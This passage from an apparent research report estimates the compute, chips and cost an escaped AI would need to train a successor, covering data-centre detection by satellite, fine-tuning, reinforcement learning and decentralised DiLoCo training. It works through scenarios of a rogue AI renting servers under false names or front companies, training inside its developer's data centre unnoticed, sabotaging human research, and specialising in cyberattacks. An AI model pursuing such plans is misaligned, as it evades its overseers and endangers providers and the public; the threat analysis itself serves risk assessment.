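| Tensor | partial results, 25 GB per GPU for each second of work | four times per layer | 0.05 seconds per second of work | over 3 minutes per second of work |
| Pipeline | results for the next server, 0.9 GB for each second of work | once per piece of the batch, in each direction | under 0.01 seconds per second of work | 7 seconds per second of work |
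| Data | gradients, 16 GB per GPU for each batch | every 14 seconds | 0.3 seconds per batch | 2 minutes per batch |

Tensor parallelism works well only inside a server or over similarly fast links. The other two methods can work over slower connections, and developers who try to split training between sites build on them.

Ordinary training is synchronous, meaning the groups wait for each other after every batch. If one GPU fails, the other seven in its server lack part of a result and stop. The other 31 servers in the group soon run out of work, and every other group waits for gradients that never arrive. If a GPU overheats and slows down, all 145,000 GPUs slow to its pace.

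With so many chips, failures are frequent. Suppose a GPU, with its share of the cables and power supplies, fails once in 50,000 hours, or a little under six years. A server with eight GPUs would then have a failure about every eight and a half months, and the whole cluster would have one about every 21 minutes. The training program regularly saves its state so that it can restart from the last save. If each failure sets the run back five minutes, the cluster loses nearly a quarter of its time. Operators therefore need technicians to replace broken parts throughout the run, as well as spare servers. An AI that rented the cluster would depend on the provider's staff for these repairs and would probably be in touch with them every day for 100 days.

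### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Over 100 days, that is an average of about 130 MW, or a sixth of what the city of San Diego uses. At Colossus 1's power use per chip, a site with 145,000 H100s needs about 200 MW for its computing hardware, compared with 3.5 MW for the 2,500 GPUs in the example run. With the newer GB200 processors in the first part of Colossus 2, the same computing capacity would need only about 57,000 processors and 125 MW.

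A site that uses this much power needs equipment that is hard to hide. Epoch AI identifies large data centres from company announcements, news reports and other public data, then studies satellite images, permits and company disclosures. If it knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip. Otherwise it estimates the power from the cooling equipment, since the electricity chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI says its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

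For Colossus 2, this method gave an estimate close to the figure disclosed later. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in images from September 2025 and calculated that they could cool about 200 MW. SpaceX later put the site's first cluster at about 210 MW in its S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public. By June 2026 the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW and enough power equipment for about 900 MW. Images also showed the gas turbines that xAI had put just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

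Epoch AI also tracked Colossus 1 through documents, including a disclosure by the electricity provider, a permit for gas turbines and an environmental group's appeal against the permit. Satellite images showed when cables connected a new substation to the building. When xAI removed some of the chillers in September 2025, before the new cooling towers were ready, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's usable compute by about a quarter for two months.

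Epoch AI mainly looks for data centres that will reach roughly 100 MW, and it says that smaller ones are harder to find. Its estimates show how much power a site can draw, not what the chips are doing, and many customers can share one building. Satellite images also reveal little about who is using a site. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, but an image from mid-June showed no major changes since February except some solar panels. Construction would therefore not reveal an AI that rented an existing data centre, but the AI would still need a contract with the owner.

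### Few sellers and a named customer

The world has enough AI chips for many training runs the size of Grok 4's, so the total number of chips is not the obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The 145,000 H100s for a Grok 4 run would be about 0.7 percent of all those sold. Epoch AI expects the stock to roughly triple again in 2026, to about 60 million, well above the roughly 40 million in AI 2027's forecast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google were equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone.

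The five developers in the table probably used fewer than half of the chips that were running at the end of 2025. The last column shows how long each developer would take to complete 350 million GPU-hours if it could put all its chips on one run.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Time for a Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 8 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 9 days |
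| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 12 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 15 days |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 24 days |

About 10 million H100-equivalents were running elsewhere, nearly 70 times what the Grok 4 run needs. But Epoch AI lists smaller AI companies, recommendation systems and people running open-weight models among their likely users, and few of these have the 145,000 linked chips the run needs. In Epoch AI's data on individual sites, about two dozen reach that size by the autumn of 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI own most of these sites, and most of the sites already have a named user.

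Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Training Grok 4 on Colossus 1 would take about 52 days and cost up to $2.2 billion at that rate, though Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. The deal was between two well-known companies and became public at once, and SpaceX has since had to describe its data centres to investors.

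If an AI tried to sign such a contract through a front company, the seller would have good reason to find out who the customer is, where the money comes from and whether it will last for the whole billion-dollar deal. A new company with no products and no known staff would also attract attention from competitors and journalists, who follow these deals closely. A customer that takes most of a building can hardly hide among other customers the way someone renting two GPUs can.

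A contract for 145,000 H100s may become less remarkable as data centers grow. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI expects a Google site to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in late 2027. The Grok 4 run would use only 7 percent of that capacity. But a successor that could compete with the models of 2027 would need a much larger run, and the leading developers may leave less compute for others. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 percent to about 80 percent within five years.

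### Where two scenarios put the training

AI 2027 assumes training runs far larger than Grok 4's. Agent-0, the first model in its forecast, takes 10^27 FLOP by May 2025, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Agent-2 takes 2×10^28 FLOP, and the company then adds 10^28 FLOP each for Agent-3 and Agent-4. By late 2027, 95 percent of training compute goes to post-training, which improves a model that has already been pre-trained, so each new model builds on what the company already has.

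In the forecast, Agent-4's additional 10^28 FLOP come from about 2.9 million H100-equivalents running for about four months. Renting that much compute on the open market, about 7 billion GPU-hours, would cost between $17 billion and $28 billion. At the end of 2027, the company spends 35 percent of its compute on experiments and 20 percent on training runs. Agent-4 works on its successor, Agent-5, inside the company, so it doesn't have to pay rent or find linked chips, because the company has already bought them for this purpose.

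In Ånestrand's version, Agent-4 escapes in October 2027 and begins developing Agent-5 outside the company's data centres. His planning notes don't specify how much compute this takes. He expected only a short delay, because Agent-4 would probably have made some progress before it escaped, and he noted that Agent-5 in AI 2027 is considerably smaller than Agent-4. A smaller model takes less compute to run, but training it can still take a great deal.

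If training Agent-5 took another 10^28 FLOP, the rogue population of mid-2027 would have enough chips in total. Its 1.7 million instances, with two H100s each, could supply the GPU-hours in 85 days if they did nothing else, but the GPUs are in separate pairs. Even if Agent-4 found algorithms that cut the requirement twentyfold, it would still need a run the size of Grok 4's, which would take either 145,000 linked H100s for 100 days or a way to train well on GPUs that aren't linked. Ånestrand's short delay therefore depends on a much larger gain in efficiency or on a training method that works across scattered machines.

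An AI that stays inside its developer's data centre avoids all of these obstacles. Satellite images or power permits would not expose it, because the building draws the same power whether the chips are training the model the developer wants or one Agent-4 designed for its own goals. Only someone with access to the company's systems could tell the difference, and AI 2027 assigns just 4 percent of the company's compute to monitoring its AIs.

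## A cheaper successor: DeepSeek-V3 and further training of existing models

A successor only has to be better than the AI that builds it, so it does not have to come from a training run as large as Grok 4's. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the best of its day, with less than one percent of the GPU-hours used for Grok 4. An AI that already has a model can use even less compute by skipping pre-training and training that model further.

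### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
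|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

On 2,048 chips, this takes about 57 days. This real run is close to the example run. 6ND gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and each chip did about 3.4×10^14 useful FLOP/s, slightly below the rate assumed here. DeepSeek reached this rate despite slower links, partly by using 8-bit arithmetic and partly by writing software that moves data between servers while the chips calculate.

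DeepSeek states that the widely quoted $5.6 million covers only the official training and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure assumes rented chips and excludes the cost of buying a cluster or paying staff. If DeepSeek used as much compute for experiments as for the final run, which would be modest by OpenAI's standards, the compute bill was over $11 million. An AI could save some of this by following DeepSeek's published recipe.

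DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of 2024, though slightly behind Claude on engineering tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines models' scores on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4o scores 1.77, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.97, and GPT-5, from August 2025, 2.65. The paper also converts these scores into the length of task a model can complete. By that conversion, models at DeepSeek-V3's level could do tasks that take a person roughly 7 to 15 minutes, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take about three hours.

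The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year. If that rate continued after GPT-5, the frontier in October 2026 would be near 3.3, and a model at DeepSeek-V3's level would be 1.3 to 1.5 points behind, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An AI that repeated DeepSeek-V3's training run today would get a model much weaker than the best open-weight ones, and probably weaker than itself.

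### Cheaper ways to improve a model

The smallest step is fine-tuning with a small set of added weights. The training program freezes the original model's weights and trains two thin matrices added next to each large one. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67 million weights, while two added matrices of 8,192 by 16 have about 260,000 in total, or 0.4 percent as many. The program doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, so the compute required falls from six FLOP per parameter per token to about four. For the dense example model, training on 100 million tokens takes about 11 GPU-hours, or $22. With small batches, one or two H100s have enough memory. A run this short can teach a model a format or a narrow skill but is unlikely to make it much more capable in general.

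Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek used it to give DeepSeek-V3 some of the reasoning ability of its R1 series, and reports that distillation "notably improves" V3's reasoning performance. All of the post-training, including distillation, took 5,000 GPU-hours. That figure presumably excludes the compute used to develop the stronger model.

A larger example comes from Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI that had only been pre-trained. The model has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. Prime Intellect first trained it on about 217 billion tokens of public data, much of it reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. By the usual formula, that takes about 11,000 GPU-hours,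 or less than a day on the company's 512 H200s, though the real figure is probably higher because the texts were long.

To train a better successor through distillation, an escaped AI would need a teacher stronger than itself. If it is the strongest model it has access to, distillation can only give it a smaller version of itself that costs less to run. It could buy output from a stronger closed model, but the company selling that output can see the requests. Public datasets avoid this problem, but by the time someone publishes one, the model that wrote it may no longer be stronger than the escaped AI.

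Reinforcement learning does not need a better teacher, as long as a program can check the results. INTELLECT-3's second stage used maths problems with known answers, programming tasks with up to 15 test cases each, logic puzzles and several other kinds of task. Both stages and the experiments for them used the 512 H200s for two months. If every chip ran the whole time, that is about 740,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The table compares INTELLECT-3 with GLM-4.5-Air, Zhipu AI's finished version of the same base model, and with DeepSeek-R1, the main teacher.

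| Benchmark | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 75.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 15.9 |

The finished model did better than its teacher on four of the six tests, which distillation alone would be unlikely to achieve. Because GLM-4.5-Air had also been post-trained, the table shows Prime Intellect's improvement over that version rather than the base model's total gain. The improvement is largest in mathematics, programming and MMLU-Pro, and very small on the two hardest sets of questions. Senghaas and colleagues ran all the tests themselves and report that the scores were still rising when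 the run ended.

A model can also learn a useful skill from a much smaller training run. To test their web-search tasks, the same team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 884 examples and then gave it 122 steps of reinforcement learning. It learned to answer complex questions by searching the web and reading pages.

| Method | Example | Chips | GPU-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small added weights | dense example model, 100 million tokens (calculated) | 1–2 H100s | 11 | a narrow skill or format |
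| Distillation | first stage of INTELLECT-3 | 512 H200s | about 11,000 (calculated) | a base model that can reason at length |
| Reinforcement learning | INTELLECT-3, including distillation and experiments | 512 H200s | up to 740,000 | 1 to 8 points above GLM-4.5-Air |
| Pre-training | DeepSeek-V3, including post-training | 2,048 H800s | 2.8 million | a new model at GPT-4o's level |

The three cheaper methods all rely on somebody else's pre-training. This doesn't stop an AI that has its own weights, because its developer has already paid for that pre-training.

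### What reinforcement learning needs a cluster for

Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into inference, which produces the model's attempts at tasks. In each step of the INTELLECT-3 run, the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks. The program scored each attempt and subtracted the average score for that task. If 4 of the 16 attempts were right and a right answer is worth 1, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The program then changed the weights to make the better attempts more likely. It filtered out tasks that the model always solved or always failed, because every attempt's score then equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

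The run used 60 servers with eight H200s each. Sixteen servers updated the weights, while the other 44, with 73 percent of the chips, generated attempts. Each step took about 25 minutes, or 200 GPU-hours. The team first tried running the generating servers as one linked system, but adding servers soon stopped helping. It then ran each server independently, and output grew in proportion to the number of servers.

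In principle, those 44 servers could each have been in a different place. The finished attempts from one step contain at most 270 million tokens, or about a gigabyte of text. The new weights take up 212 GB at two bytes each, and sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 28 minutes. That is slightly longer than a step, so the generating servers would work with weights that are one or two steps old. The INTELLECT-3 run accepted attempts up to eight steps out of date. Servers could also pass the weights on to each other, so the central cluster wouldn't have to send 44 copies.

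Prime Intellect had already separated the two jobs this way for an earlier model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system in which trusted central machines update the weights while scattered, untrusted machines generate the attempts. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained with AMD chips, describes one stage in which generation ran ahead of the updates and another in which it waited for them. Waiting ensures that every attempt comes from the current weights, but with slow links it would leave the generating servers idle much of the time.

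To repeat the INTELLECT-3 run, an AI would therefore need 128 linked GPUs instead of 480. It could rent the rest one server at a time, as it would for ordinary copies. Sixteen linked servers are a moderately large order, but a provider would have far less reason to ask questions than about the 313 servers in the example run. The AI could also use fewer linked servers and accept a slower run. Its existing copies might supply attempts through their normal work, at least on tasks whose results a program can check.

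At the frontier, splitting the work this way still requires a very large cluster. If Agent-5 in AI 2027 took 7 billion GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and 16 of every 60 chips had to be linked, the updates would occupy about 780,000 linked H100s for 100 days. Reinforcement learning reduces the cluster needed by a factor of about four, which matters for a small run but makes little difference to one this large.

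### Cheaper training for everyone

Better algorithms and data keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability, but the rate is disputed. The standard estimate, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), is a threefold reduction per year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates, of about threefold and about fourfold per year.

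*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this includes post-training. MIRI's overall guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

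Critics think the method exaggerates the reduction in training compute, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data. Later models are also more likely to reason at length, so they take more compute to run, which offsets part of the saving in training. But Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who has criticised MIRI's method, agrees that threefold is too low for developers who are catching up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the reduction at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that changing some statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It adds that much of the progress may come from better data. That would help an AI with little compute, since it could download datasets like the ones Prime Intellect used.

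The table shows how many GPU-hours it would take to reach the level of two earlier models, two years after each came out.

| Reduction per year | DeepSeek-V3's level, end of 2026 | Grok 4's level, mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 310,000 | 39 million |
| 20-fold | 7,000 | 880,000 |
| 60-fold | 770 | 97,000 |

The bottom row is hard to believe, since it implies that anyone could train a model at GPT-4o's level from scratch for about $1,500. Even the middle row is uncertain, because it extends a guess about one year to two years. But if the true rate is anywhere near 20-fold, an AI with a few million dollars could afford to train a model at Grok 4's level about two years after Grok 4.

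By then, others will have more capable models. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) distinguish two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every actor get more performance from the same budget. The largest investors also benefit from the performance effect, so they usually reach new capabilities first. They can then use their better models for defence, for example to detect and respond to cyberattacks by weaker models.

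Grok 4 took about 150 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, while a fixed budget buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year as chips improve. At these rates, the largest run after three years would use about 6,900 times as much compute as a run on DeepSeek-V3's budget. If everybody has the same algorithms, this gap is the same whether algorithms improve 3-fold or 60-fold a year. If leading developers keep their best methods secret, the gap grows faster.

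A larger gap in compute doesn't always mean a larger gap in ability, though. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that models with small budgets will catch up because additional compute improves models less and less. It estimates a model's prediction error, or loss, as L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7, where C is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Under this formula, the error can't fall below 1.7 however much compute a developer adds. For compute equal to DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's, the errors differ by 0.092. With a threefold algorithmic gain each year, the difference falls to 0.065 after three years, even though the ratio of compute has grown to 6,900.

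Gundlach and colleagues are less sure that this applies to models that learn through reinforcement learning, or to contests in which a small advantage decides who wins. They also calculate that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct steps in a row. These cases cover much of what an escaped AI would do, because it would carry out long tasks, often against people using better models to stop it.

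Surpassing its present self and surpassing its opponents' models are therefore different goals for such an AI. To earn more from freelance programming, or from fraud against people with poor defences, it only has to improve on its present self, and a few hundred thousand GPU-hours of reinforcement learning may be enough. To break into systems that a frontier model protects, it may have to beat that model, which would usually take compute on the scale of a leading developer. It might avoid needing that much compute by specialising. Pilz and colleagues point out that small models have outperformed GPT-4 in narrow fields such as finance, although they were much worse overall. An AI could put all its training into one kind of attack, which might work if the defenders have spread their training more widely.

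### Whether a misaligned AI would want a successor

An AI that has the resources to train a successor may still decide not to. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the fullest argument for this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He starts with the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI: its goals may differ from theirs, almost any goal gives it a reason to seek power and resources, and nobody knows how to ensure it has the right goals. He argues that an AI considering a more capable successor has the same reasons to fear it.

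Salib argues that an AI can't simply give its successor its own goal, because training rewards behaviour and doesn't directly determine what a model ends up wanting. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. The AI then trains a better successor with the same reward, but the successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor does better on the measure used in training, but it competes with the first AI for the world's metal. To pass on its own values, the first AI would have to find them among billions of weights, which human researchers can't yet do.

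Salib expects an AI to understand this danger first, then become able to improve itself, and only later become able to solve the problem of goals. He therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly human level, at least if the AIs could influence it. He thinks a small number of such AIs could agree not to build successors, and might even sabotage human research. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* independently concludes that a misaligned AI that can't solve alignment won't build a more powerful one.

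The opposite view is more common among people who worry about AI takeover. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that greater intelligence helps, but only if the improved AI still has the same goal.

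Copies partly avoid this problem because they start with the same weights. Salib sees two remaining problems. Large groups can behave in ways that none of their members intended, and if the original's goal is to bend metal itself, each copy will have that goal for itself and compete with the others. He considers faster hardware a fairly low-risk improvement. If he is right, a cautious AI would spend its money on inference even when training would bring a better return, and the danger from rented compute would come mainly from many copies of existing models.

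Further training raises the same worry in a weaker form. Salib explicitly includes an AI that updates its own weights, since it may end up with different goals. But a short run usually produces a model closer to the original than training a new one does, and the AI can compare the two versions before continuing. Changes made by adding a small set of weights are the easiest to undo, because removing those weights restores the original model exactly. One objection is that a changed model would want to keep its new goals and might hide them. An AI could reduce that risk by leaving its money and accounts with unchanged copies until it had tested the new version, though a test can miss a difference that only shows up later. Reinforcement learning is riskier than a small fine-tuning run because it rewards results without specifying how to reach them, which is how the successor in Salib's example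 came to prefer casting.

Aligning a successor may also be easier in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each generation of AIs only has to align a successor slightly more capable than itself, and may find it easier than people do to interpret another AI. The essay is about trustworthy AIs, but the same steps would help a misaligned one. Errors could still add up over many generations.

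Whether the AI should build a successor also depends on its chances without one. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of achieving its goals on its own, and a successor with the same goals would have a 20 percent chance. Building the successor is then worthwhile if there is more than a 10 percent chance that it shares those goals. If the AI were secure and had a 15 percent chance on its own, it would want to be at least 75 percent sure. An AI on rented servers, with providers closing its accounts and better models coming out every few months, is much closer to the first case. Human developers reason in a similar way when they continue development because a competitor would otherwise get there first.

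Salib's argument is also about a typical AI, but it would take only one that is reckless, mistaken or indifferent to what its successor wants to build a successor. His hope that AIs could agree to hold back relies partly on there being few of them, and Ånestrand's scenario has 100,000 by November 2026. If one percent were willing to take the risk, there would be a thousand builders, though their GPUs would be in a thousand places.

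## Training on scattered machines: INTELLECT-1 and later runs

A thousand AIs with two GPUs each have almost enough chips for the example training run, but chips in ordinary training exchange too much data to be so far apart. Since 2023, several teams have trained language models on machines in different countries by having the machines exchange far less data, so training may not require all the chips to be in one place.

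### The DiLoCo algorithm

Most of these runs use a version of DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Each site, which can be one server or a whole data centre, keeps a full copy of the model. One round of training works like this:

1. All sites start from the same weights, and each takes a different share of the training data.
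2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of ordinary steps, typically between 30 and 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with, which gives its total change for the round.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second program, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and ends the round at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. It fell by an average of 0.08, so simple averaging would set it to 0.92. The outer optimiser instead treats 0.08 as a gradient and adds part of the changes from earlier rounds, which is called momentum. If the weight has been falling for several rounds, it might end up at 0.90. Momentum produces a much better finished model than simple averaging, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard,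 Rush and colleagues, 2026).

The result differs from that of ordinary training because the copies become different from each other during each round. In the first experiments, training across eight sites still worked as well as ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data.

A model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each is 20 GB in size, which takes 160 seconds to send at one gigabit per second. The table assumes that a training step takes ten seconds and that the GPUs wait during each exchange.

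| Sites exchange data | Time computing | Time sending | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| after every step | 10 seconds | 160 seconds | 6% |
| every 100 steps | 1,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 86% |
| every 500 steps | 5,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 97% |

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect, which later trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster, tried this at a larger scale in late 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes how 30 contributors supplied servers with eight H100s each, in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia. The run started with four servers and used up to 14 at once, or 112 GPUs. It trained a 10-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens in 42 days.

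Each server trained alone for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes, and then the servers exchanged their changes at one byte per weight. They passed partial sums around a ring, so each server sent nearly twice the size of the update, or about 20 GB. With servers only in the United States, the exchange took a median of 103 seconds, and the GPUs spent 96 percent of their time computing. With servers on all three continents, the exchange took 469 seconds, and the share fell to 83 percent.

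The finished model was weak even for 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, it scored 37.5 percent. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, released in 2023 and trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1 and 46.9 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, INTELLECT-1 did worse than both. These models used different training data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts INTELLECT-1 at about the level of a small Qwen model trained with similar compute in the same period, which suggests that scattering the machines hurt performance only modestly.

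INTELLECT-1 took about 6×10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth of the example run.

### The runs of 2025 and 2026

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of the same name, with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens. The run took about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Anyone with a server of eight B200s could join, and a blockchain-based system scored and rewarded contributions. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and an average of 17 contributed to each round.

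A 72-billion-parameter model would normally require each site to send 288 GB at four bytes per weight. The Covenant software sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and rounded each to two bits, which reduced the update to about 2 GB. Each site kept what it hadn't sent and added most of it to the next round's changes, so smaller changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

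Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, so the GPUs were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. They give speed limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but at those speeds a participant would need about ten minutes, not 70 seconds, to download 2 GB from each of 19 others. The numbers fit better if the limits apply to each of a participant's eight GPUs, in which case the run needed faster connections than the paper suggests.

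The table shows results from Lidin and colleagues' own tests of Covenant-72B, two earlier models trained over the internet, and two models similar in size to Covenant-72B but trained in one place. Consilience is a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research's Psyche network.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | over the internet | over the internet | over the internet | in one place | in one place |
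| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as the two centrally trained models, with less training than either. But LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training data, which may have made up for some of the performance lost to distributed training. Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU, though Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from an unfinished project. Covenant-72B took about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, so an AI that already runs one of the best open-weight models would gain nothing from repeating that training run.

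Another company disputes the claim that Covenant-72B is the largest run of this kind. 0G Labs (2026) said in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, over one-gigabit-per-second connections. It also said that it was retraining the model in public and would release the weights at the end. Until outsiders can test those weights, they have little basis for comparing the model's quality with Covenant-72B's.

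Pluralis Research used a different method to include much smaller machines. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. 330 machines contributed, mostly with consumer GPUs. Each held only one of the model's seven blocks of layers, so none needed enough memory for the whole model. For every piece of a batch, the machines passed each other results compressed about a hundredfold. Machines holding the same block occasionally averaged a small part of their weights in the background.

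For the same nominal computing power, the system produced 63 percent as many tokens as a centralised H100 setup. It produced 170,000 tokens per second in total, or about 9×10^15 useful FLOP/s, which is what 22 H100s would deliver at the rate assumed here. An AI with access to ordinary cloud accounts could get the same computing power by renting three servers.

### What still limits scattered training

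With DiLoCo, each site must have enough memory to train the whole model. At about 11 bytes per parameter, the figure used for the larger hypothetical model, an eight-H100 server can hold a model of up to 58 billion parameters. The dense example model needs 440 GB, so it fits. A mixture of experts is harder to train this way because all its experts have to fit. For GLM-5, a site would need about 13 linked H100 servers. Pluralis's method doesn't require each site to hold the whole model, but it requires more frequent communication.

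Larger models also have larger updates. Epoch AI estimates that rounding INTELLECT-1's changes to four bits and sending only a quarter of them would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. Since a larger model also needs more training data, the run could use about 64 times as much compute. Sending parts of the model in turn while the GPUs keep working would allow another factor of about four. Nobody has shown that all these techniques work together at that scale, and several of them slightly reduce the model's quality.

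Adding sites brings diminishing returns, because each site learns from a smaller share of the data before the sites average their changes. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly: Scaling Laws for DiLoCo* (2025) compares runs with different numbers of sites. Epoch AI estimates from its results that a developer needs 1.5 times as much compute to train the same model at eight sites as at one. If the trend continues, 10,000 sites would need six times as much. Douillard, Rush and colleagues are more optimistic. With eight sites, their models of 2 to 9 billion parameters matched ordinary training, and they found that the method compares better as models get larger.

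Machines also drop out. INTELLECT-1's software removed a server after six seconds without a signal and continued with the rest. But when 4 of 12 servers dropped out at once, training became unstable, and the team went back to an earlier save. In the Pluralis run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that the model got worse when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in averaging.

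When an AI rents machines under false names, a closed account has the same effect on its training run as a failed server. A scattered run can continue if one provider closes one account, while a run in a single cluster would end. If a check led providers to close a third of the accounts on the same day, the AI would lose a third of its chips, and this could still set the run back.

Newer software tolerates larger losses of hardware. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, a central program combines the updates that have arrived without waiting for the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, with each chip failing about once a year. With eight independent groups of chips, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could drop failed sections. The groups can also use different kinds of chips,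 which would suit an AI that has to take whatever it can rent.

### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that slow connections probably wouldn't prevent a frontier-scale training run over the internet. The harder problem is getting enough chips. The largest internet-wide runs at the time had used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Their scale had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet-wide runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will do so this decade.

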